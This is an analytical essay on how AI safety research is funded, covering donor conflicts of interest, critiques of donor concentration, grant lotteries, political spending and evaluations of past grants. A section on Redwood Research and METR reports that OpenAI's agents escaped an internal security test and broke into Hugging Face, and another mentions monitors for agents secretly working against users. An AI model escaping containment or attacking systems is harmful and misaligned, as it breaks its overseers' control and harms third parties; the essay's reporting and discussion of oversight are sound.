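A donor who owns part of an AI company may hesitate to pay for work that would lower the company's value. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, partly to remove any suspicion of this conflict of interest. Tuna told Forbes India that they also wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy.

After the transfer, the couple cannot personally profit from those shares. But if the vehicle pays for causes they choose, they still have more to give away when Anthropic does well. A donor who mainly wants to give money away may care about that nearly as much as about private wealth. The transfer also doesn't determine who votes the shares or decides when to sell them.

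Under its policy of 22 October 2026, Coefficient by default gives shares from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. It will pass on shares from new investments immediately, to keep its work on AI policy "credibly independent", according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund reports that the investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

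Suppose Coefficient held $100 million of shares in a company, and an applicant wanted money to campaign for compulsory safety tests that would cut the company's value by 10%. Approving the campaign would cost Coefficient $10 million on top of the grant. Under the new policy, the malaria charity, which has no say over AI grants, would bear that loss.

The separation is incomplete, because Coefficient has supported the foundation for 15 years. If the foundation raised $200 million from the shares, Coefficient could cut its own malaria grants by the same amount and spend the money on something else, and so still profit from the shares. This is probably a small problem for now, because the foundation says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, which would let it spend both the proceeds of the shares and Coefficient's grants.

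The policy applies to future investments, so it does not affect the Anthropic shares. The words "by default" also allow exceptions, and the policy would be more convincing if Coefficient promised to publish them. Staff who recommended an investment will still want the company to succeed, because its failure would reflect badly on them. Coefficient has a list of companies whose shares staff may not trade privately, and its policy on personal trading also covers bets on prediction markets.

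None of these rules covers the people who may soon be the field's largest donors. The shares that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away were worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If they own equal amounts, as Forbes has estimated, each pledge was worth about $16 billion, more than Good Ventures' assets. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that one of the seven, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic.

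Coefficient funds independent scrutiny of AI companies, and Berger also wants to advise newly rich donors who work at them. On 30 October, eight days after announcing the equity policy, Coefficient appointed Joe Huston to expand its advice to major philanthropists. A researcher who criticises Anthropic with Coefficient's money could annoy people whom Coefficient hopes to win as clients. Giving away shares does not remove this conflict of interest. Coefficient could keep its advisers out of decisions on grants for scrutinising a client's company, or refuse clients who work at AI companies, as Astralis refuses money from employees of the major ones. Refusal would be costly if most new money for AI safety comes from those employees.

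Tallinn has a similar conflict of interest, because he invested early in Anthropic and influences FLI's positions. This does not seem to have softened those positions, since the ban on superintelligence that FLI demands would probably greatly reduce the value of his shares.

### *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. They mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines hopes for a vast technological future with the view that losing that future would be the worst possible outcome. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built these values into the whole field's definitions and methods. Because policies based on these values would also affect people who do not share them, Cremer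 and Kemp wanted a wider range of people to help decide which risks count and what to do about them.

The claim about money appeared mainly in a post Cremer wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum when the paper came out. She reported that some colleagues had urged her and her co-author not to publish. Several feared that funders would turn against them or their institutes, and the two had lost friends and collaborators over the dispute. Cremer concluded that having so few donors in the field discourages criticism even if no donor asks for silence.

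An institute with many independent donors can publish critical work with less risk of closure than one that depends on a single funder. Suppose that an institute has a budget of £2 million, gets £1.2 million of it from one funder, and its director thinks that a critical paper carries a 5% chance of losing that grant. The expected loss is £60,000, but losing the whole grant could close the institute. If ten funders gave £120,000 each and decided independently, each with the same 5% chance of leaving, the expected loss would still be £60,000, but the chance of losing at least half of the £1.2 million would be less than 1 in 10,000.

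This works only if the ten funders are independent. If they all consult the same few evaluators, the institute's chance falls back to near 1 in 20. An institute's donors can look more varied than they are, because Moskovitz gives through several funders and some evaluators work for more than one funder.

Cremer's evidence is two authors' testimony about private conversations. It shows that some of their colleagues were afraid, which is a large part of what she claimed, but it does not show that any funder punished a critic. The people who advised against publication may also have thought the draft was weak, and authors are not the best judges of whether a reviewer dislikes their argument or their conclusion.

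Defenders of the funders can argue that people who wanted to suppress disagreement would be unlikely to pay for it. The paper came out, and readers of the forum discussed it at length. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind about AI.

These contests are good evidence that the funders wanted to hear arguments about their beliefs, but weaker evidence that they wanted criticism of their power. A professor with a permanent post can enter at no risk, but a researcher whose contract is ending may still choose another topic, since a prize does not replace a salary. Cremer's claim is difficult to test because the public never sees the papers that people decide not to write. An anonymous survey of grantees could at least show how many had dropped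 a project because they feared losing funding.

Journalism has the same difficulty. Transformer, which covers AI policy, disclosed in its article on Anthropic's wealth that Coefficient was its primary funder. The article still discussed Coefficient and its ties to Anthropic, and the disclosure let readers take the funding into account.

### Published reasons, outside directors and lotteries

In the post, Cremer called for smaller funding bodies, less reliance on technology billionaires, protection for whistleblowers, money for work critical of the field, and more openness about how funders make decisions. Critics have since proposed other changes, including outside directors and lotteries.

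The easiest first step would be for funders to publish a page on every grant above $1 million, giving the main argument for it, the main doubt and any personal ties to the recipient. For Coefficient's two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks, this would have meant at most 232 pages in 2025. Some biosecurity grants would need vaguer descriptions. This would not stop a funder from favouring its friends, but it would make a pattern of favouritism easier to see.

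Outside directors would help most at FLI and Foresight, where the board controls the money. An outsider should have no grants from the institute, no job that depends on its donors and no family tie to another director. At Coefficient, an outsider could ask awkward questions and slow down a bad decision, but Tuna and Moskovitz could still fund whatever they liked directly. The board's votes could bind them only if they gave it legal control of a large part of their money, which few living donors do.

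A lottery would leave some funding decisions to chance, so no person would control them. Staff would first remove weak or dangerous proposals, then draw the winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this for one type of grant since 2013, and the British Academy began a trial for its small research grants in 2022. In its 2026 round, grantmaking.ai had money for only 33 of the 91 applicants that reviewers endorsed. A draw would have given each of the 91 about a 36% chance, even if a donor disliked them.

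Reviewers could still keep a critic out at the first stage, so the rules for that stage would have to be public. A lottery also ignores real differences in quality. This matters little for small grants that reviewers can barely tell apart, but a lot when one applicant is clearly ten times better than another. A lottery would suit grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for individual researchers, who also have the least protection of any applicants if they offend a funder.

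## Relations with AI companies, universities, governments and critics

Donations can pay for researchers, but the institutes need AI companies to give them access to unreleased models and governments to make safety rules compulsory. They disagree about how closely to work with either. Some scholars criticise the institutes for funding work on remote dangers over present ones, and some politicians think their money is used to frighten the public.

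### Building, restricting and overseeing

Foresight mostly pays for protective technology, such as secure software and computing equipment that people own. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants governments to restrict dangerous development, and much of Jaan Tallinn's giving has the same aim. According to Manifund, his priorities include data centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, committees with veto power, and off-switches. Coefficient Giving pays for technical research and for outside groups that examine AI companies' systems while development continues.

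| | Foresight | FLI and much of Tallinn's giving | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Defences that work even if nobody slows down | Laws that slow or stop the most dangerous work | Better safety methods and outside checks |
| Needs from AI companies | Very little | Obedience, once a law exists | Access to models and staff |
| Likely way to fail | Defences arrive late, or help attackers too | No law passes | Companies ignore the findings |

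The funders use more than one strategy. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for a prize to whoever gets leading AI companies to inspect one another, under independent supervision, for security risks such as leaks and agents that escape from test environments. The plan will work only if the companies cooperate. Tallinn will also add one dollar for every two from other donors, up to $5 million, so the prize could reach $20 million.

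Restriction and oversight also depend on each other. A law that allows only safe systems on the market requires a way to test safety, and without a law, a company can ignore a bad test result. Coefficient supports people who are trying to develop such tests.

Foresight's strategy is harder to combine with Tallinn's. Certifying data centres and building controls into chips would work best if a few large, known sites did all the most advanced computing. Foresight funds projects that spread computing among many owners. Tallinn nevertheless helps fund both approaches, with about $1.1 million going to Foresight in this year's main round.

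FLI and Coefficient differ in their approach to AI companies. Coefficient's grantees often need a company to give them access, while FLI wants a law against what the leading companies are trying to build. A campaigner could argue that outside checks make a reckless race look responsible. A researcher could reply that outsiders need access to a laboratory to find out what went wrong there. Both could cite the events of 2026 in support.

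### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the companies' main joint venture with private donors. It began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from the founders of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropists including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. The fund chose its latest 11 grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Among them, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users, and the nonprofit SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm.

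These projects are useful, but the companies pay little for them. The fund's total budget since 2023 is less than 3% of what Coefficient gave in 2025.

The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, an association of AI developers, then took over and now decides which outsiders get the fund's money to test AI developers' products. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research. Applicants who want to study whether companies should build these products at all would probably have to seek funding elsewhere.

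### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits to investigate: Redwood Research, and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which measures what AI systems can do. They published a 91-page report on 26 August.

Redwood did not have to rely on OpenAI for funding. Manifund puts Coefficient's grant to Redwood at more than $70 million over two years. Stan gives $36 million, which might be one year's share. But OpenAI still limited the investigators' independence by choosing them and controlling what they saw. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to OpenAI that "hand-picked investigators" had received six days of supervised access. He added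 that they themselves could not rule out errors in their analysis, which they had done partly with AI.

The report hurt OpenAI even though the company had chosen the investigators. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, cited it in a letter of 9 September, in which he accused the company of continuing its tests after it knew that its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior". He asked 16 questions and requested answers by 1 October. The next company may invite gentler investigators, or none. A legal right of entry for investigators would remove that choice, which is an argument for combining Coefficient's strategy with FLI's.

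In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. His post drew nearly five million views, and he called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the claims without checking them. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it extensive free access to their models.

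Forbes valued the Anthropic shareholding at $500 million in November 2025, but later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, not far below the entire assets of Good Ventures. Moskovitz replied that the shares are all in the couple's foundation and that he gains nothing personally.

None of this is evidence that anyone softened an evaluation. If the shares did influence the people they helped to fund, those people would probably be lenient towards Anthropic and harsh towards its competitor, OpenAI, so METR's work on Anthropic is the place to look for bias. METR could state in each evaluation of Anthropic how much of its funding comes from people or charities that own Anthropic shares, to help readers judge.

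### Grants to professors and centres at universities

A grant to a professor gives a funder little control. The FTX Future Fund paid for some computer scientists to skip a semester of teaching to do research. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, says in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that these scientists thought of the money as just another grant and did not ask what its donors wanted to achieve. She meant this as a warning about naivety, but such grants can be fairly harmless, since a professor with a permanent post can take the money, publish a result the funder dislikes and still have a job.

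A whole centre depends more on its donor. Open Philanthropy launched Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with $55 million in 2019 and later added $38.9 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), an article hostile to the funder. The total is about 17 times Berkeley's first grant for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The money paid for researchers on technology and national security at a university that officials already knew. Ben Buchanan ran the centre's project on AI and computer security. A podcast later introduced him as the architect of America's first export controls on AI chips, and he now advises Anthropic. One career is weak evidence about a whole centre, but it shows how people can carry ideas from a donor's grantee to a government and then to a company.

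Many safety researchers work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own institutions, they avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) Universities still help connect researchers across the field. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of who wrote 200 papers with whom, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers but were more insular than universities and nonprofits. The analysts chose the papers by hand, starting from well-known ones, so the pattern may not hold for lesser-known work.

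### The Alignment Project

The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from governments, companies and charities. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Pooling lets a small backer like the Tactical Opportunities Fund support projects it could not have reviewed alone, and lets a company pay for research without appearing to have chosen the recipients.

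Nobody has published how much each backer gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether the funding is mainly public or mainly private. This matters because the AI Security Institute also tests the leading companies' models. Paying into a research pool is much less worrying than paying for the tests themselves, but a public body that relies on companies for part of its programme has a reason to keep them happy. Publishing the contributions would show how strong that reason is.

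### Fellowships and the fight over state laws

A policy fellowship pays a specialist to work temporarily in a government department or a legislator's office, which gets help it could not otherwise afford. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He gave no source for the figure. He asked how much attention this takes up, and what other views of AI legislators might hear if the money supported a wider range of people.

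Ten million dollars is less than 2% of the field's funding in 2025, according to Manifund's figures. It could still have a large effect in Congress, where a fellow may be the only person in an office who knows much about AI. Legislators can ignore a fellow's advice, and will sometimes have good political reasons to. Metcalf's complaint would be easier to judge if funders listed each fellow, the office they work in and who paid for them. Other donors could fund fellows who work on discrimination or labour, which would answer his complaint better than abolishing the existing places.

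Groups that want AI laws disagree about which ones. In 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would turn the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthen the government body that tests AI systems. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development. Leicht reports in *The Flood* that prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan.

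The groups reasoned that public concern about AI was growing, so they would get a better deal by waiting. They had also allied with trade unions and child-safety campaigners, who care more about the state laws than about extreme risks. Leicht liked the draft and admits that this colours his view. He accepts that waiting is a reasonable bet but thinks it unwise for almost the whole movement to make it. If new donors from AI companies can find only a few lobbying groups to support, they will add to that bet and give opponents an obvious target.

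Two European funders, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic, are offering about $10 million through Astralis's call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea can make AI safer. These countries supply parts of the chip industry and could check whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement. The call also gives the funders useful work to support if the US government turns against them.

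### Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, asked how the AI safety community develops and keeps itself going. Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began the study in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was pouring in, and published it in the journal *First Monday*. They examined four kinds of activity:

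- online forums and career advice
- forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its community-building and research reinforce each other. In their illustration, a student joins a university club, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows career advice from the community's forums. She gets a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Such people spread the community's ideas as they move into companies, universities and policy organisations.

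A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), calls the study an ethnography and uses its findings to warn that a close community relying heavily on trust and reputation can become a monoculture, where everyone shares the same mistaken assumption and nobody is well placed to notice. It also proposes rules, such as compulsory publication of research materials, that would let outsiders check the community's claims.

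The study describes the community well but cannot show how much donors changed it. FTX's money may have led people to worry about AI, or it may have gone to people who already did. Physicists and economists also have mentors, prizes and shared jargon, so having them does not show that a field's conclusions are wrong. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out other communities, so readers cannot tell whether AI safety is more insular than AI ethics or chemistry.

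Their choice of sites may also have made the community look more united than it is, because forums and prize competitions attract people who already accept the basic ideas. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in the field for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to the field's standard views than he expected. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but people who share a culture can still disagree about whether AI is likely to seize power.

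The study appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors told Hendrix they did this because reviewers elsewhere had discouraged the authors from writing about power. That explanation may well be true, but the arrangement resembles one that critics dislike in AI safety, where people who share an outlook judge each other's work.

### Do distant dangers crowd out present harms?

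Scholars of AI ethics study the harm that AI systems already do, such as biased hiring decisions. Many argue that concern about extinction diverts money, talent and attention from this work, and that people who are already badly treated lose the most. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Lazar and Nelson point out in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" staff who deal with abuse of existing products.

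The argument that AI safety takes resources from research on biased algorithms is weakest for donors' money. If Moskovitz and Tuna gave less to AI safety, they would more likely give the money to work on malaria or farm animals than to that research. The argument is stronger for companies, which may fund both kinds of work from one budget. It is also plausible for recruitment, because a good computer science graduate can take only one job and AI safety has well-funded fellowships.

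The best evidence on whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms concerns public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that readers can hold both worries at once, though a parliamentary committee with little time for AI has less room to consider both.

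Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. Using keywords, they classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Researchers clearly still write about ethics, although nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the donors. Sorting by keyword probably also put many papers on ordinary reliability and security under "safety", so the figures are a poor measure of research on extinction in particular.

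The study's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, compared with about half if pairing were random. But this figure seems to leave out everyone who has written on both subjects, because the separate rates for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% if one counts only collaborations between specialists. The gap between specialists is real, but authors of mixed work made up 51% of the network.

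Some of the work serves both camps. A method that reveals how a model reaches its answers could help a safety researcher catch deception and help someone who was refused a loan find out why. Roytburg and Miller addressed their paper to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conferences, partly funded by FLI, bring the two camps together.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

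In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, 2025) reports that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that worry about AI and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

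Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. The same poll, which appears in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. A campaign aimed at Americans is unlikely to explain the Dutch figure. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about.

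Weiss-Blatt's total passed $1 billion when she added FLI's $665 million gift from Buterin to earlier totals of $500 million and $883 million, according to a post preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*. But $665 million is the gift's stated value, which FLI never had in cash, and most of the money was unrelated to public campaigns.

Her October 2026 count reached $2.879 billion by adding past grants, transfers between organisations and projections. Each is legitimate to record, but their sum is not an amount that anyone has spent. Such a total could count a dollar of Buterin's gift three times, first when FLI received it, again when FLI moved it to the Lightcone Foundation, and again when that foundation sent it back. Projections can also greatly inflate the total before any money moves, since forecasts for 2026 are more than triple the giving of 2025.

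Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors dominate the field, and some of them pay for persuasion. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarises a Washington Post report on FLI, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation, which work with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence. But FLI spent only about $1.9 million on media and outreach in 2024, and much of the field's money goes to technical research that few voters will hear about. The count Sacks used as a measure of propaganda actually measures how rich the donors' network is.

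Later critics have cited larger sums. The Bull Moose Project claimed in 2026 that a network around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and that its members had pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's report on this claim deceptive. Moskovitz and Tuna had given just over $4 billion to all causes by late 2025, with the largest share going to global health, so the total almost certainly includes a lot of global health spending, such as mosquito nets.

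Critics have also used Coefficient's older grants against it. In February 2026, Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* brought up its spending on criminal justice reform, which Coefficient says it ended in 2021. Because Coefficient funds many causes, opponents of its work on one can use its grants for others to discredit that work.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges coordination after the Hugging Face incident. Its best evidence concerns Encode AI, which helped to organise a letter in July 2026 calling for a slower pace of automated AI development. Encode lists FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, so these donors did help to pay for one of the organisers. But the 1,300 employees of AI companies who signed the letter had just learned that OpenAI's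 agents had attacked another company, so they had reason for alarm without any prompting from donors. The article also wrongly claims that Tallinn leads both funders.

### Political money on both sides

AI companies and their owners also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Nathan Leamer, who runs it, has accused the "doomers" of putting America's lead in AI at risk. He also told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders, according to its article *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny it.

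Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, also has undisclosed donors. It has passed at least $5.5 million from them to political committees, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Its only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its first priority for AI, so it should expect voters to ask who its other donors are.

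Two congressional inquiries in September 2026 related to these disputes, but neither targeted Coefficient, FLI or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hawley's inquiry concerns OpenAI and used research by a group that Coefficient funds. In the other, two Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to examine a network around Neville Roy Singham, a businessman in Shanghai. They accuse the network of funding opposition to American data centres. They also asked whether donor-advised funds had concealed the source of foreign-directed money, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). Moskovitz and Tuna give partly through donor-advised funds, so they would also be named if Congress required the host charities to disclose their donors.

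## What the grants and meetings have achieved

Grants directly produce papers, trained people and new organisations, which may influence what governments, companies and other scientists do. The purpose is to lower the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody can observe that risk directly.

According to a paper discussed under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, new preprints and forum posts on AI alignment rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. This count doesn't measure how useful they were.

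Influence is harder to trace because several groups usually push for the same change. For example, donors paid for years of work on DNA screening before the White House tightened its rules, but some large suppliers and the heads of three AI companies also wanted compulsory screening. It is therefore unclear how much of the new policy is due to donors.

A reduction in risk is very hard to observe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a programme halves it, the chance of avoiding one over the next ten years rises from 90.4% to 95.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the programme had worked.

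### The counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a funder gives $100,000 to a summer school that does 10 units of good, and the school had a 60% chance of getting the same money from someone else. There was a 40% chance that the school needed this grant, so the grant added an expected 4 units of good there. Each added unit cost $25,000, compared with $10,000 if the grant is credited with all 10 units.

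This estimate is still incomplete, because in the 60% of cases where the other funder would have paid, she can now spend her $100,000 elsewhere. If her next choice does 5 units of good, the grant adds another 3 units on average (0.6 × 5), for a total of 7.

The best project to fund can depend on how the other funder would spend the money it saves. Suppose the alternative to the summer school is a book that does 6 units of good and has a 10% chance of other funding. Counting only these two projects, a grant to the book adds 5.4 units on average and a grant to the summer school adds 4. If the other funder would spend the money it saves on work that does 5 units of good, the summer school grant adds 7 units (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5) and the book grant adds 5.9 (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5). A funder should therefore avoid a popular project only if the other likely donors have nothing good to do with their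 money.

Funders rarely find out what would have happened without them. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe an exception in their report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from May 2023 to March 2024. While the fund was considering a year's stipend for a biosecurity researcher, the researcher found other funding for most of the year, and the fund paid only the remaining $17,000. If the fund had decided faster, it would have paid the full stipend and might have taken credit for the whole year's work.

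Open Philanthropy tried to estimate its own effect on the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to add its $1,186,000. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This works out at about $200,000 for each of those six, but the estimate is uncertain because, without the extra money, the institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by giving every project less.

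Several funders can claim the same success. The research organisation FAR AI received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters. If a new team needed money from two of them, each could truthfully say that the team would not exist without its grant, and adding up the two claims would count the team twice.

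Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, claims that funders like Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. He may well be right about organisations for which Coefficient was the only large funder. But he is describing his own profession, and the people who can best judge whether a grant was decisive are usually those who made or received it.

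### What became of 23 small grants

Outsiders have seldom reviewed a funder's grants one by one. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) does so for 23 grants that the fund had made at least two years earlier.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
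| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If all six projects with unknown outcomes had also done so, the share would be 74%. Sempere's summary gives a lower figure of 30 to 40%. He found that disappointing, but thought it might be about right for a fund that was supposed to take risks.

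Sempere mostly searched the web and two online forums and contacted few people, so anyone who worked quietly was likely to end up in the bottom row. When he followed up some of these cases, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. A colleague, Ozzie Gooen, suggested the review, and Sempere names no funder for it. Readers cannot check most of his individual verdicts, which he kept private to spare people a public judgement that might be wrong.

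The ratings compare each project with expectations, and a project can meet expectations without needing the money. Sempere noticed that people with experience in the work they proposed did much better. They were also the most likely to have carried on without a grant.

One of Sempere's two published examples is Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and received $39,000. His videos drew about 20,000 views each before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant as more successful than expected, but noted that the videos' value depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change. The fund kept supporting Miles. By the time it reported on a later grant of $121,575, he had released a long video after about a year without a new one.

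The fund's own report gives more detail about individual grants, but the fund's managers chose which grants to highlight and wrote the report partly to help donors decide whether to give. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 for a master's degree at Stanford. He published several papers, and four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to accepted him. He had top grades and had already led Stanford's AI alignment group, so he would probably have done well without the grant. Mukobi makes the smaller, more believable claim that the grant let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs.

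Experts disagreed about the value of the fund's grants to Logan Smith and others to study sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable patterns inside a language model. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, thought that research on the method, by these researchers and by Anthropic, was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic had published much more convincing work at around the same time. If so, the grants added little to what researchers knew. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to study the method, so the grants may have been more useful as training.

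Outsiders cannot examine grants worth $1.3 million, between a fifth and a quarter of the fund's money, because 25 grantees asked the fund to keep their names out of its public reports and another 13 asked not to be reported on at all. Manifund's public proposals make later checks easier, but a staff member, Richardson, wrote its review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. He called it a set of "low-confidence hot takes" and also invited donors to fund the next year's programme.

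### What brought people into the work

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who were already doing promising work what had led them there, to decide which recruiting and training efforts were worth funding. Claire Zabel led the project with Eli Rose, who published the main findings in *Introduction & Takeaways*.

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to complete a questionnaire, most of them recommended by advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity, and 217 replied, an unusually high response rate. The questionnaire probably took about three hours, and each respondent could take $200 or direct it to a charity.

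The survey asked about 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with effective altruism. It also included an open-ended question about what had most increased the good each person expected to do.

| Source of influence | Share of credit among the 34 items | Share when individual people are included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Books, posts and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
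| Local groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |
| Conversations with particular people | not included | about 30% |

The last column comes from only one of the survey's measures, but it gives some support for convening, since people often get advice and introductions at meetings. Open Philanthropy also found that the Centre for Effective Altruism's conferences accounted for most of its score, which was one of the highest.

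The Future of Humanity Institute and Nick Bostrom's writing also scored well. No single item received more than 10% of the credit, though the best received about 40 times as much as the worst. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would do more than 100 times as much as the rest. If credit is spread this widely, a funder has less reason to put everything into its favourite programme.

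The survey recorded almost nothing about people who lost interest or were put off by the movement, which is a serious gap. If a student group recruits ten good researchers and drives away twenty others, the survey counts only the ten. It also missed most people outside the advisers' networks, and newcomers the advisers did not yet know well. Most of the influences it recorded probably date from 2015 to 2018.

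Respondents had reason to be polite because Open Philanthropy could see their names and was a likely source of money for many of them and for the organisations they were rating. Rose encouraged frank criticism and got some, particularly of organisations associated with the rationalist movement (people who try to improve their own reasoning, many of whom worry about AI). Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, but some of its advisers worked at organisations on the list, which is harder to correct for.

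The scoring also depended on the funder's opinion of whose careers mattered. Advisers estimated the expected value of each respondent's career, and Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by these estimates. OpenAI scored far better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to receive high weights and to credit their employer. Someone who thinks that working at OpenAI does more harm than good would want to give those answers negative weights.

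### Counting the people

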